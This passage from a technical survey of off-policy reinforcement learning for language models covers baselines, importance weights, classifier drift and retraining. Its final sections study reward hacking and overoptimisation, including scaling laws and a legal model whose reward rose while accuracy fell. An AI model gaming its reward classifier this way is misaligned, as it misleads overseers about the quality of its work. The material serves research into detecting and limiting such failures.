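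Arnal and colleagues prove that the limit policy is never worse than the logging policy if the baseline is below the average reward. Once the baseline reaches the average, this guarantee no longer holds and the policy generally collapses to a single response. In a simulation with 100 options, the number of surviving options dropped suddenly to one when the baseline reached the average. Repeating the process with the new policy as the logging policy couldn't recover the lost options. A very low baseline avoids the collapse but makes learning slow.

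For language models, they set the baseline relative to the average reward of eight responses to the same prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and replaced the data-generating model only every 250 steps. Accuracy tended to improve as the baseline rose towards the average, but collapsed when the baseline reached or exceeded it. All seven runs with the baseline exactly at the average collapsed, and they recommend setting it about 0.1 below the average when rewards are 1 and −1.

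The lowered baseline also outperformed GRPO, which likewise compares each response with the average for its prompt but clips importance ratios as PPO does. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), by another team, provides a partial check. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, but GRPO scored higher on the three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME.

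The TOPR experiments seem to show the opposite. They varied the baseline to change the share of the total weight that goes to positive examples. A baseline equal to the average reward always gives a share of 50%. If half the responses are correct, lowering the baseline by 0.1 raises the share to 55%. TOPR did best at 10–20%, which requires a baseline well above the average. The difference probably comes from the importance weight, which lets TOPR emphasise bad responses because their effect on training fades. Without the weight, the same emphasis causes collapse, so a baseline tuned for one method is unsafe for the other.

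Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when the expected training update is zero at the best policy. They prove that this requires either importance weights for whole responses or a penalty β log(π/π_ref) subtracted from each reward, with the average penalised reward for the prompt as the baseline. In the second design, every response has the same penalised reward at the policy with the best penalised value, so subtracting the average leaves zero for every response.

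Within the penalised design, lowering the baseline slightly also acts as pessimism. The guarantee then requires the log to cover only the policy one hopes to match, not every candidate policy. The reduction in the baseline is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the size of the log. These theoretical results assume correct rewards and at least two logged responses per prompt, but a production log usually has one.

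### Future Policy Approximation

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Choi et al., 2025) starts from a simpler method that multiplies each update by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, π(y|x)^(1/T), where T is the number of tokens. Unlike an importance weight, this factor needs no propensity and stays in a usable range for long text.

The geometric mean also falls very slowly as a response becomes less likely. If a 200-token response becomes 1,000 times less likely, its importance weight falls by the same factor, but the geometric mean falls by only 3%. In a long training run, the probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions both kept declining, and accuracy dropped after about 14,000 steps.

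Oh and colleagues blame gradient entanglement. A correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem share many steps and symbols, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. The gradients from incorrect solutions were also larger, so they tended to outweigh those from correct solutions. DPO has a related weakness. It rewards a wider gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and that gap can widen while both become less likely.

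Their remedy, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), reduces the weight before the probability has fallen far. It assumes that training will continue in the direction it has taken so far. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. FPA extrapolates these from the reference model's logits h_ref through the current ones h:

future logits = h + λ(h − h_ref).

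The geometric mean of the resulting probabilities becomes the weight, while the gradient still comes from the current model. For example, if training has lowered the probability of one of two possible tokens from 0.5 to 0.4, λ = 2 gives a predicted probability of 0.23. FPA therefore weakens the push on a bad token early and strengthens it on a good token that is becoming more likely. The prediction was fairly accurate in a test on the simpler method, where extrapolating with λ = 2 reduced the KL divergence between the model at 5,000 steps and the one at 20,000 from 12.69 to 0.67.

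For the main tests, the team sampled eight solutions to each of 12,000 MATH problems and dropped problems where all eight were right or all were wrong. The table shows average accuracy in per cent across seven sets of mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Correct solutions only | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
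| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| Current-policy weight | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

The gain is large for one model and about one point for Llama. On programming tasks, FPA beat the current-policy weight by 0.8 points for Qwen3 and 1.4 for Llama.

Further tests on Qwen3 support the explanation. Using the predicted weight only for incorrect solutions gave 47.9, while using it only for correct ones made the score collapse to 18.6. Halving the penalty for every incorrect solution gave 45.1, slightly worse than leaving it unchanged, so reducing the penalty uniformly isn't enough. FPA took about three hours, including data generation, to reach 73% on a 500-problem test set. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples fresh responses, took around 17 hours on the same hardware.

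### How stale can the data be?

Work from 2026 mostly studies stale data, meaning responses that a slightly older copy of the model wrote. When *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) increased the number of training updates per batch of responses from 4 to 16, Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy dropped under GRPO and two of its variants.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tests a much higher reuse setting of 1,024. With the usual clipping of ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, training discarded many tokens and levelled off at a lower accuracy. Widening the range to 0–5 restored fast early learning, but the model collapsed midway through training. The paper attributes the collapse to negative updates on text that the current model has almost stopped producing, the same problem as in the two-response example. Old responses therefore remain informative for a long time if training limits these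 updates.

Good and bad responses are harder to balance when the log lacks propensities, the probabilities the older model assigned to its responses. *ASymPO* (2026) explains that GRPO's advantages add up to zero for each prompt, so the good and bad responses should roughly cancel. Without the older model's probabilities as a common scale, each response's contribution to the loss depends on its current log-probability. If a good response has an average log-probability of −0.2 per token and a bad one has −0.8, then with equal and opposite advantages the bad one contributes four times as much.

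### When a classifier supplies the low scores

All the training experiments in this section that compare TOPR, FPA or a lowered baseline used checkable answers. The instability and the effect of the baseline also occur with a learned classifier, because they depend on the sign of the coefficient, not on whether the score is right.

The benefit of training against bad examples is less certain, because a classifier's low scores are sometimes wrong, as with the appropriate refusals in Han and colleagues' project. Filtering would only leave those refusals out, but training against them could make the model refuse less often on other prompts too. An importance weight doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks the update only once the model has nearly stopped writing the response, whether or not the response was good.

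A high baseline makes such mistakes more harmful. Suppose half the logged responses are good and the classifier mislabels 10% of each kind. With an effective positive share of 10%, which worked well for TOPR, each positive label has a weight of 0.2 and each negative label a weight of 1.8. At the start of training, the average coefficient is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0 for a good response and −1.6 for a bad one. Training then mainly lowers the probability of bad responses, and some of that probability goes to text that is not in the log. A lower baseline is probably safer with a noisy classifier, though nobody appears to have tested this.

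A correct answer is also positive by definition, whereas a classifier's score is positive or negative only relative to a baseline. In the running example, with the average score as the baseline, only *a* counts as bad. TOPR would end with the same mix of *b* and *c* as A-LoL with uniform draws, and that mix is worse than the logging policy. Bad examples can't correct the mistake on *c*, because the classifier counts *c* as good.

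FPA may help less with chat. Oh and colleagues measured entanglement and found that the updates from preferred and rejected responses opposed each other much less in the Helpful and Harmless conversations than in MATH. They did not report FPA's results on those conversations.

There is also little evidence about training on logs from a different system. The TOPR experiments always used text from the model's own starting point, and the paper predicts numerical difficulties with other text. If the new model gives each token of a bad 200-token response 0.95 times the probability that the logging system gave it, the response's weight starts at about 0.00004. The response would have almost no effect on training from the beginning, and if most bad responses were like it, TOPR would amount to training on the good ones alone. FPA has had one test on text that the model didn't write, a dataset of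 10,000 preferences between individual solution steps, where it averaged 47.3, compared with 44.8 for the current-policy weight and 44.2 for DPO. The preferences concerned mathematics, where a wrong step is easier to identify than a bad reply in a conversation.

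## Whether the classifier stays accurate on new text

Even if training finds the policy with the highest classifier value, users may like its responses less than the old ones. The classifier learned from text that another system wrote, and it may be less accurate on text the new policy writes.

### Three parts of the shortfall

Let π̂ be the trained policy and π* the policy one hopes to match. Adding and subtracting their classifier values splits the shortfall in true value into three parts:

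V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The outer brackets are the classifier's errors. It may underrate the policy one hopes to match and overrate the trained policy. The middle bracket is the optimisation error, which is how far the trained policy falls short on the classifier's score.

In the running example, suppose the goal is to match "always b" and training produces "always c". The classifier scores b correctly, so it doesn't underrate "always b". The optimisation error is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35, which is negative because training produced a policy with a higher score than "always b". But the classifier overrates that policy by 0.85, so the shortfall is −0.35 + 0.85 = 0.50.

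On a rescored log, the guarantees for weighted estimates bound only the optimisation error. For example, with logarithmic smoothing and 100,000 entries, the chosen policy's classifier value is at most about 0.04 below that of "always b". "Always c" easily satisfies this guarantee.

When two policies are compared, classifier errors that are the same for both cancel. If the classifier scored every response 0.1 too high, the difference between the two policies' scores would still be right. This is why a classifier trained on comparisons can be useful even though its scores contain an arbitrary constant.

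### How far accuracy on the log carries over

Let e = r̂ − r be the classifier's error on a response. The gap between classifier value and true value is the average of e over the new policy's responses. If the logging policy has full support, importance weights turn this into an average over the log:

V̂(π) − V(π) = E[w(x, y) e(x, y)], with y from π0.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Therefore

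|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ √(E[w²] · E[e²]) = √C · √E[e²].

Here E[w²] is the coverage coefficient C, and √E[e²] is the classifier's root-mean-square error on the log. In the running example, the classifier is wrong only on c, by 0.85, and c makes up 1% of the log. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.85² = 0.0072, so the root-mean-square error is 0.085.

| Policy | C | Largest possible gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
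| Logging policy | 1 | 0.085 | 0.0085 |
| Always b | 3.45 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Half a, half c | 25.4 | 0.43 | 0.425 |
| Always c | 100 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The bound is exact for "always c" because the classifier is wrong only on the one response that this policy gives. For "always b" it is much too loose. C and the average error don't show which responses the classifier gets wrong, so a developer who knows only these two numbers can't tell which case applies.

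Held-out accuracy on logged text is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on text from a policy that has moved away from the logging policy. This classifier correctly ranks 95% of pairs of different responses drawn from the logging policy. But it is wrong about every pair that includes c, so its accuracy is zero for a policy that alternates between b and c.

Ordinary labels also make the error hard to measure. With yes/no labels, the average squared difference between score and label is 0.253, but it would still be 0.246 if the scores were perfect, because users disagree with each other. One way round this is to collect two independent labels for each response, subtract each label from the score and multiply the two differences. The average of these products is the classifier's mean squared error relative to perfect scores.

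For long text, the bound quickly becomes useless as s grows. Under the normal model for 200-token responses, C is about 7 when s = 0.1, and an error of 0.085 on the logged data allows a gap of up to 0.23. Scores only run from 0 to 1, so the bound stops being informative when it reaches 1, at around s = 0.16. When s = 0.3, it is about 690.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this bound for classifiers trained on comparisons. The error in the score difference between a response from the new policy and one from the logging policy is again at most √C times the corresponding error on the log, up to a constant. The error on the log becomes small with enough comparisons, provided the classifier can represent the true rewards. But the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because when one response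 almost always wins, the results hardly show how much better it is.

They also give an example in which a classifier can fit the log perfectly and still be badly wrong. Half of the logging policy's output is a response of quality 0.5. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the log, and the rest of the output is worthless. One rare response has quality 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which is which. In about 14% of large logs neither rare response appears, so a classifier that confuses them fits the data as well as a correct one. With 1,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.045 for always giving the common response and 1.41 for always giving the overrated rare response, where the actual gap is 1.

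If training fully maximises the classifier value, the optimisation error is at most zero. The shortfall is then at most

(√C(π*) + √C(π̂)) · √E[e²].

Here the logged data needs to cover both the trained policy and the policy one hopes to match. Penalties based on this bound keep C(π̂) small. The alternative is to make the classifier more accurate on the trained policy's text.

### Retraining the classifier in stages

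More labels on the logging policy's text don't necessarily make the classifier more accurate on a new policy's text. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) assume that no setting of the classifier's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, so the best setting depends on the text the classifier has to fit. With unlimited data from the logging policy, training would still reach the best setting for that policy's text, but a different setting would be better for the new policy's text.

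Correcting a classifier for one policy's text can make its scores worse on other text. For example, suppose a classifier can't distinguish response b from response c and must give them the same score. On the log, where b is far more common, the best shared score is their average approval rate, 0.58. If training moves the policy to 90% c and 10% b, the best shared score for its text is 0.15. A classifier with this score would steer the policy away from c, but also away from b, the best response, and towards response a.

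The method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), estimates the better setting from the original labels. It works as follows.

1. Sample pairs of responses from the starting model, which serves as the logging policy, and collect a preference for each pair.
2. Train the classifier on these pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by an importance weight. The weight is the current policy's probability of both responses divided by the starting model's probability of both. In the first round, all weights are 1.
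3. Train the policy against this classifier with PPO, using a penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the round.
4. Reset PPO's value network and optimiser, then return to step 2 with the same pairs and labels.

Ideally, the classifier would be retrained after every policy update, but this would take far too much compute. The language experiments instead use two or three rounds of 100,000 training samples each.

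Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted classifier's loss on the new policy's text exceeds the lowest loss any setting could achieve by at most

4WR + WL √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

W is the largest weight, L is the largest possible loss on one pair, and R measures how flexible the classifier is and shrinks as the log grows. For a fixed W, the excess goes to zero with more data, but W can be very large for text. Even with the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments, if scores run from −1 to 1, the second term alone reaches 0.69, the loss from guessing, once W is about 63. A pair of 200-token responses reaches that weight if the new policy makes each token just over 1% more likely.

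The variance is also higher for pairs than for single responses, because a pair's weight is the product of two importance weights. The effective sample size for a given prompt therefore falls with C² instead of C. Under the normal model with 200 tokens and s = 0.1, the 278,496 pairs would have an effective sample size of about 5,100. At s = 0.3, it would be less than one.

To control this, the language experiments replace the starting model's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% starting model and 10% current policy, which caps every weight at 10. They then raise each weight to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 1.0023, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still gets a weight of 0.986, so in practice this is almost ordinary retraining.

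The results are nevertheless good. An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs and judged the trained policies in place of people. The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses that the reward model rated above the dataset's reference response. The summarisation task uses Reddit posts, and the largest policy was trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, three rounds |
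|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are large for summaries and about three points for chat. Only the Pythia 1B summary results come from more than one run. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and the judgements instead, the method's summary win rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO. The method took 653 minutes on eight A100 processors, and PPO took 549.

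However, the importance weights probably explain little of this. In a single-run ablation, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original classifier but moving the penalty's reference point to the latest policy gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The rest may come from retraining itself, because a new classifier makes somewhat different mistakes from the one the policy has learned to satisfy. A classifier retrained with equal weights would test this, but the ablations don't include one. In another set of runs, exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend.

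The clearest evidence that the weights themselves help comes from a toy problem that used them unmodified. A policy chose points in a square, and a network with four hidden units learned a reward surface that was too uneven for it to represent everywhere. Under standard PPO, the true reward rose and then fell. With weighted retraining, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

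To use OCRM, a developer needs the original preference labels, the starting model's probability for every labelled response, and permission to change the classifier. A developer who downloads a finished classifier may have none of these.

### Adapting to unlabelled text

New responses are easy to generate, so another approach is to learn from them without labels. Ackermann and colleagues tried one such method, Reward Learning on Policy, which creates its own labels. It samples ten responses to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has enough responses, the method labels one of its responses as better than one from another group. The method did worse than PPO in three of four settings. If a policy has already moved to c, most of its responses are c, so the method would label c as better.

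*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains the classifier to treat labelled and unlabelled text alike. The classifier represents each text as an embedding and has two output layers. One learns to score responses from the labelled comparisons. The other, the critic, learns to give labelled text higher values than unlabelled text, subject to a limit on how quickly its output can change. The largest difference the critic can achieve estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one collection of embeddings into the other. Training alternates between updating the critic and updating the underlying language model to reduce this distance.

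Their theorem bounds the classifier's error on the new text by its error on the labelled text plus (K/2) times this distance, where K limits how quickly the score can change. This bound can hold only if preferences depend on the embeddings in the same way in both kinds of text. Suppose the labelled text consists of a's and b's and the new text of c's. If training gives c the same embeddings as a and b, the distance is zero and c gets a score between 0.5 and 0.6, although only 10% of users like it.

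The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows the share of comparisons that the classifier ranked correctly, except for the essays, where it shows a rank correlation with the essay scores.

| Labelled text and new text | Labelled text only | With adaptation | Trained on labels for the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
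| Clean to noisy internet posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten examples to a full safety dataset | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Adaptation closed the whole gap for translated text, where only the language changes and the content stays the same. It closed only about a seventh of the gap for essays, where two simpler methods did as well. A policy in training is a harder case than any of these because it moves towards responses the classifier scores highly. Nobody chose the new text here for its scores. The method changes the classifier's internal representation, so it can't work with a frozen classifier.

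### Correcting the estimate instead of the classifier

Doubly robust methods can use logged preferences to correct the value estimate without changing the classifier. Xu and colleagues show that when training optimises the corrected estimate, the bound on the shortfall contains the product of two errors, one in the reward model and one in the reference policy (the model that stands in for the logging policy). The bound for PPO contains the reward model's error, and the bound for DPO contains the reference policy's. If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01.

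This advantage depends on a good estimate of the logging policy. If an imitation model understates each token's probability by 1%, its relative error for a 200-token response is 0.87, so the product of the two errors is only slightly smaller than the reward model's error alone. The theory also assumes an upper limit on the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the logging policy's. This limit can be huge for text, but the bound doesn't show its size because it is included in the constants.

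In an experiment on film reviews, the team knew both the true preferences and the true reference policy, so they could make either one wrong on purpose. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, or the reference policy with a model that lacked its fine-tuning. The estimate still became accurate as the log grew when only one was wrong, but when both were wrong, its error was much larger and hardly fell beyond 800 entries.

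They also trained on human preferences from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Using the same preference model as PPO, the method won 57% of comparisons against PPO, with GPT-4o as judge, and did about as well as DPO. A version with a more flexible preference model did best on prompts from the dataset. Like other doubly robust methods, this one needs real feedback and can't correct a classifier on a rescored log.

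### Confounded feedback

Jin and Syrgkanis explain that when users choose their own model, their tastes can bias its logged ratings. A classifier trained on such ratings inherits the bias. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, give hate speech as an example. People who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful comments and to rate them well, so a classifier trained on these ratings learns that some hate speech is good.

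Suppose that in the running example, 10% of users love c and everyone else dislikes it, so its true approval rate is 10%. If users can choose a style and 95% of the people who get c are its fans, its logged approval rate is 95%. A classifier that scores c at 0.95 matches the log. Testing it on held-out entries from the same log reveals no error, and adding more entries only makes the wrong score more certain. Weights based on the response's overall probability don't help either, because they don't account for who received it.

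Crowdsourced datasets often avoid this bias because they assign texts to readers at random. Causal preference optimization (CPO), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, maximises the importance-weighted average of the outcomes, with the probability of assigning each text in the denominator. A doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model ĝ, which predicts readers' reactions and plays the role of the reward classifier:

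(1/n) Σ [π(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ)] (rᵢ − ĝ(yᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ [π(ỹⱼ)/q(ỹⱼ)] ĝ(ỹⱼ).

Here p(y) is the probability that the experiment assigns text y. The m texts ỹ come from a fixed language model q, so training doesn't require fresh samples from the changing policy. As with other doubly robust estimates, correct probabilities compensate for errors in ĝ, so a developer can train ĝ on a large confounded log and correct it with a small randomised dataset.

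If the experiment assigns texts from a fixed collection, every other text has an assignment probability of zero, so a language model can write texts outside the experiment's support. Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little after the model is fine-tuned on the collection. Their experiments also use probabilities from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B instead of the known assignment probabilities, so the guarantee for known probabilities doesn't strictly apply.

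In one experiment, researchers assembled short texts about the Hong Kong protests at random from prepared passages. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. For each trained policy, the table shows the outcome model's estimate, the correction from real ratings, and the sum of the two.

| Training method | Outcome model | Correction | Corrected estimate |
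|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the texts | 24.8 | −0.3 | 24.5 |
| Outcome model only | 25.0 | −2.8 | 22.3 |
| CPO | 24.7 | 1.3 | 26.0 |
| DR-CPO | 24.9 | 0.3 | 25.2 |

Training against the outcome model alone slightly raised that model's own estimate but lowered the corrected estimate by more than two points. The correction of −2.8 estimates how much the outcome model overrates the policy trained on it. These figures have no error bars and come from stabilised weights. CPO also did better in GPT-4's judgements than both fine-tuning and training on the outcome model alone. On a dataset of hateful and ordinary comments, where outcomes were easier to predict, training on the outcome model improved the corrected estimate, and DR-CPO did best.

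To test a badly confounded classifier, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every Hong Kong rating before training the outcome model. Training on that model alone then gave significantly worse results. DR-CPO, which still had the correct ratings for its correction term, improved, though they don't explain why. Real confounding is usually subtler than a complete reversal, and a production log without random assignment would contain no correct ratings to fix it with.

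## How optimisation exploits the classifier's errors

Training against a frozen classifier moves the policy towards responses that score highly, including some whose scores are too high. The classifier's errors on those responses then matter more, even though they haven't changed.

### Reward hacking, overfitting and the wrong target

Training that moves a policy from π₁ to π₂ is reward hacking if

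V̂(π₂) > V̂(π₁) and V(π₂) < V(π₁).

Whether training meets the definition of reward hacking depends on which two points are compared. A policy may improve for 1,000 updates and then lose half of that improvement over the next 1,000. The second stretch is reward hacking even though the final policy is better than the original. A gap between V̂ and V isn't enough to count as reward hacking. If V̂ rises by 0.2 and V by 0.1, the classifier exaggerates the improvement, but the policy has still improved.

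Overfitting the log can look like reward hacking. In the example with 100 rare responses, one lucky approval gave a bad response an enormous weighted estimate, which a larger log would have corrected. On a rescored log, a developer can check for overfitting by sampling new responses from the trained policy and scoring them. If the high estimate was due to chance, the new responses score lower. After reward hacking, the new responses also score highly, so more sampling doesn't reveal the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect overfitting and reward hacking through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite sample.

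A classifier can also predict its labels perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the labels are heart reactions, and users give hearts to friendly but useless replies. If r is the share of users who would give a heart, training raises both V̂ and V while the answers become less useful. New labels on the trained policy's text would reveal reward hacking but not this problem, because the new hearts would match the classifier's predictions. The developer needs a different kind of label to detect it. Many papers call both problems reward hacking.

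### Why the highest scores are too high

Suppose the classifier's score for a response is the response's quality plus an independent error. Quality and error are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively. If a developer draws 100 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, its score averages 2.80 and its quality 2.24. The error averages zero across all responses but 0.56 for the one kept, because overrated responses are more likely to have the highest score.

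Gao and colleagues give the general formula for this selection effect. With means of zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

which is 80% of the score in this example. If quality and error vary equally, half of any high score is error.

This effect alone can't make the policy worse, because a higher score still implies a higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall in their experiments, which they attribute mainly to errors that grow as the policy moves away from the classifier's training text. They use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the classifier may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well beyond the point where the extra length helps.

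Such an error can be small and hard to see in the log. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses that the starting model writes 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and acceptability correlate strongly on the starting model's text, at 0.88. But the worst response has the highest score, by 0.02, so a policy that fully maximises the score always gives that response.

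Other errors do no harm. If the classifier scored c in the running example at 0.05 instead of 0.95, it would still be wrong, but training would lead to the best policy, "always b". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2025 work by Khalaf and others on selecting among a model's outputs. In that work, the true value can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

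### What repeated optimisation does

One round of reward-weighted training multiplies each response's probability by its score and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the developer then samples a new dataset from the updated policy, scores it and trains again, the second round multiplies each probability by the response's score again. The table shows the effect in the running example, assuming that training converges in each round.

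| Rounds | a | b | c | Classifier value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.534 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 66% | 33% | 2% | 0.541 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 42% | 43% | 15% | 0.610 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 8% | 21% | 71% | 0.841 | 0.237 |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.102 |

Each round multiplies the odds of c against a by 1.9 and against b by about 1.6. After five rounds, b is more common than at the start, but the growth in c outweighs this benefit. The classifier value rises in every round, so it does not indicate when to stop.

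Repeated passes over the original log get no further than the second row, because c always makes up 1% of that log. With fresh sampling, the classifier's error increases c's share of the training data each round, from 1% in the first to 1.8% in the second, 3.1% in the third and 5.4% in the fourth.

Leaving out the importance weight makes the fixed log safer here. Importance weights imitate fresh sampling, so they partly remove the protection. A fixed log also can't stop a model from learning a style the classifier overrates and using it in responses outside the log.

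The damage also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In the running example, this raises the true value to a peak of 0.559 at n = 6. The true value falls back to 0.525 at n = 16 and to 0.363 at n = 64, where almost half of the selected responses are c. The peak is higher than with reweighting because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of c's lead over b has no effect.

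Best-of-n with a small n optimises more strongly than it appears to if the model trains on the winners. If four responses are each already the best of four, choosing the best of them is the same as choosing the best of 16. Three rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-64 if the model learns to imitate its winners perfectly each time. Han and colleagues used four responses at a time in their project at Meta, over roughly 10,000 training steps, although each step changed the model only slightly.

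### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in real language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and treated the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the true value.

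Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting policy. The gain in true value was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly it fades. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), about 37% of the distance at which its gain falls back to zero.

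The team chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best, not by deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which the team chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between classifier value and true value was also nearly the same for both, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting errors. Gao and colleagues warn that this may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the classifier.

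The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of what retraining the classifier would achieve. If k classifiers in turn each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Going from one classifier to two helps as much as going from two to four, so each additional classifier helps less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, also with diminishing gains.

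*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate classifier. With GPT-4's judgements as the true value, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline in true value and may have made it worse.

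Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the largest achievable gain. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and suits any given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

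σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit, K, applies because a policy near the starting model can't concentrate on very rare responses. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. About 2pM of these suit the prompt, and nothing is known about the others, so a policy can do no better than pick the top response from those 2pM. Once K exceeds about log(pM), the data can't support further improvement.

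To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained classifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each classifier, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest true value. For the smallest classifiers, the peak gain closely followed √log M (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and M itself fitted much worse (0.571). If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

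The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. Its ideal classifier scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so optimising too hard against it brings no benefit but does no harm. Real classifiers also extrapolate, and they can be badly wrong when they do. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected from existing samples instead of training a policy, and they have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

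The decline can also start very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward on the training batches rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a test on 320 questions after training, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If that is an average per token, as is common in training logs, the divergence for a 200-token answer would be about 1.4, which isn't especially small.

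### When a few errors are enormous

Developers often penalise a policy's KL divergence from the starting model, hoping that a policy that stays close to that model can't exploit large errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error greater than t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so extreme errors are rare but not negligible.

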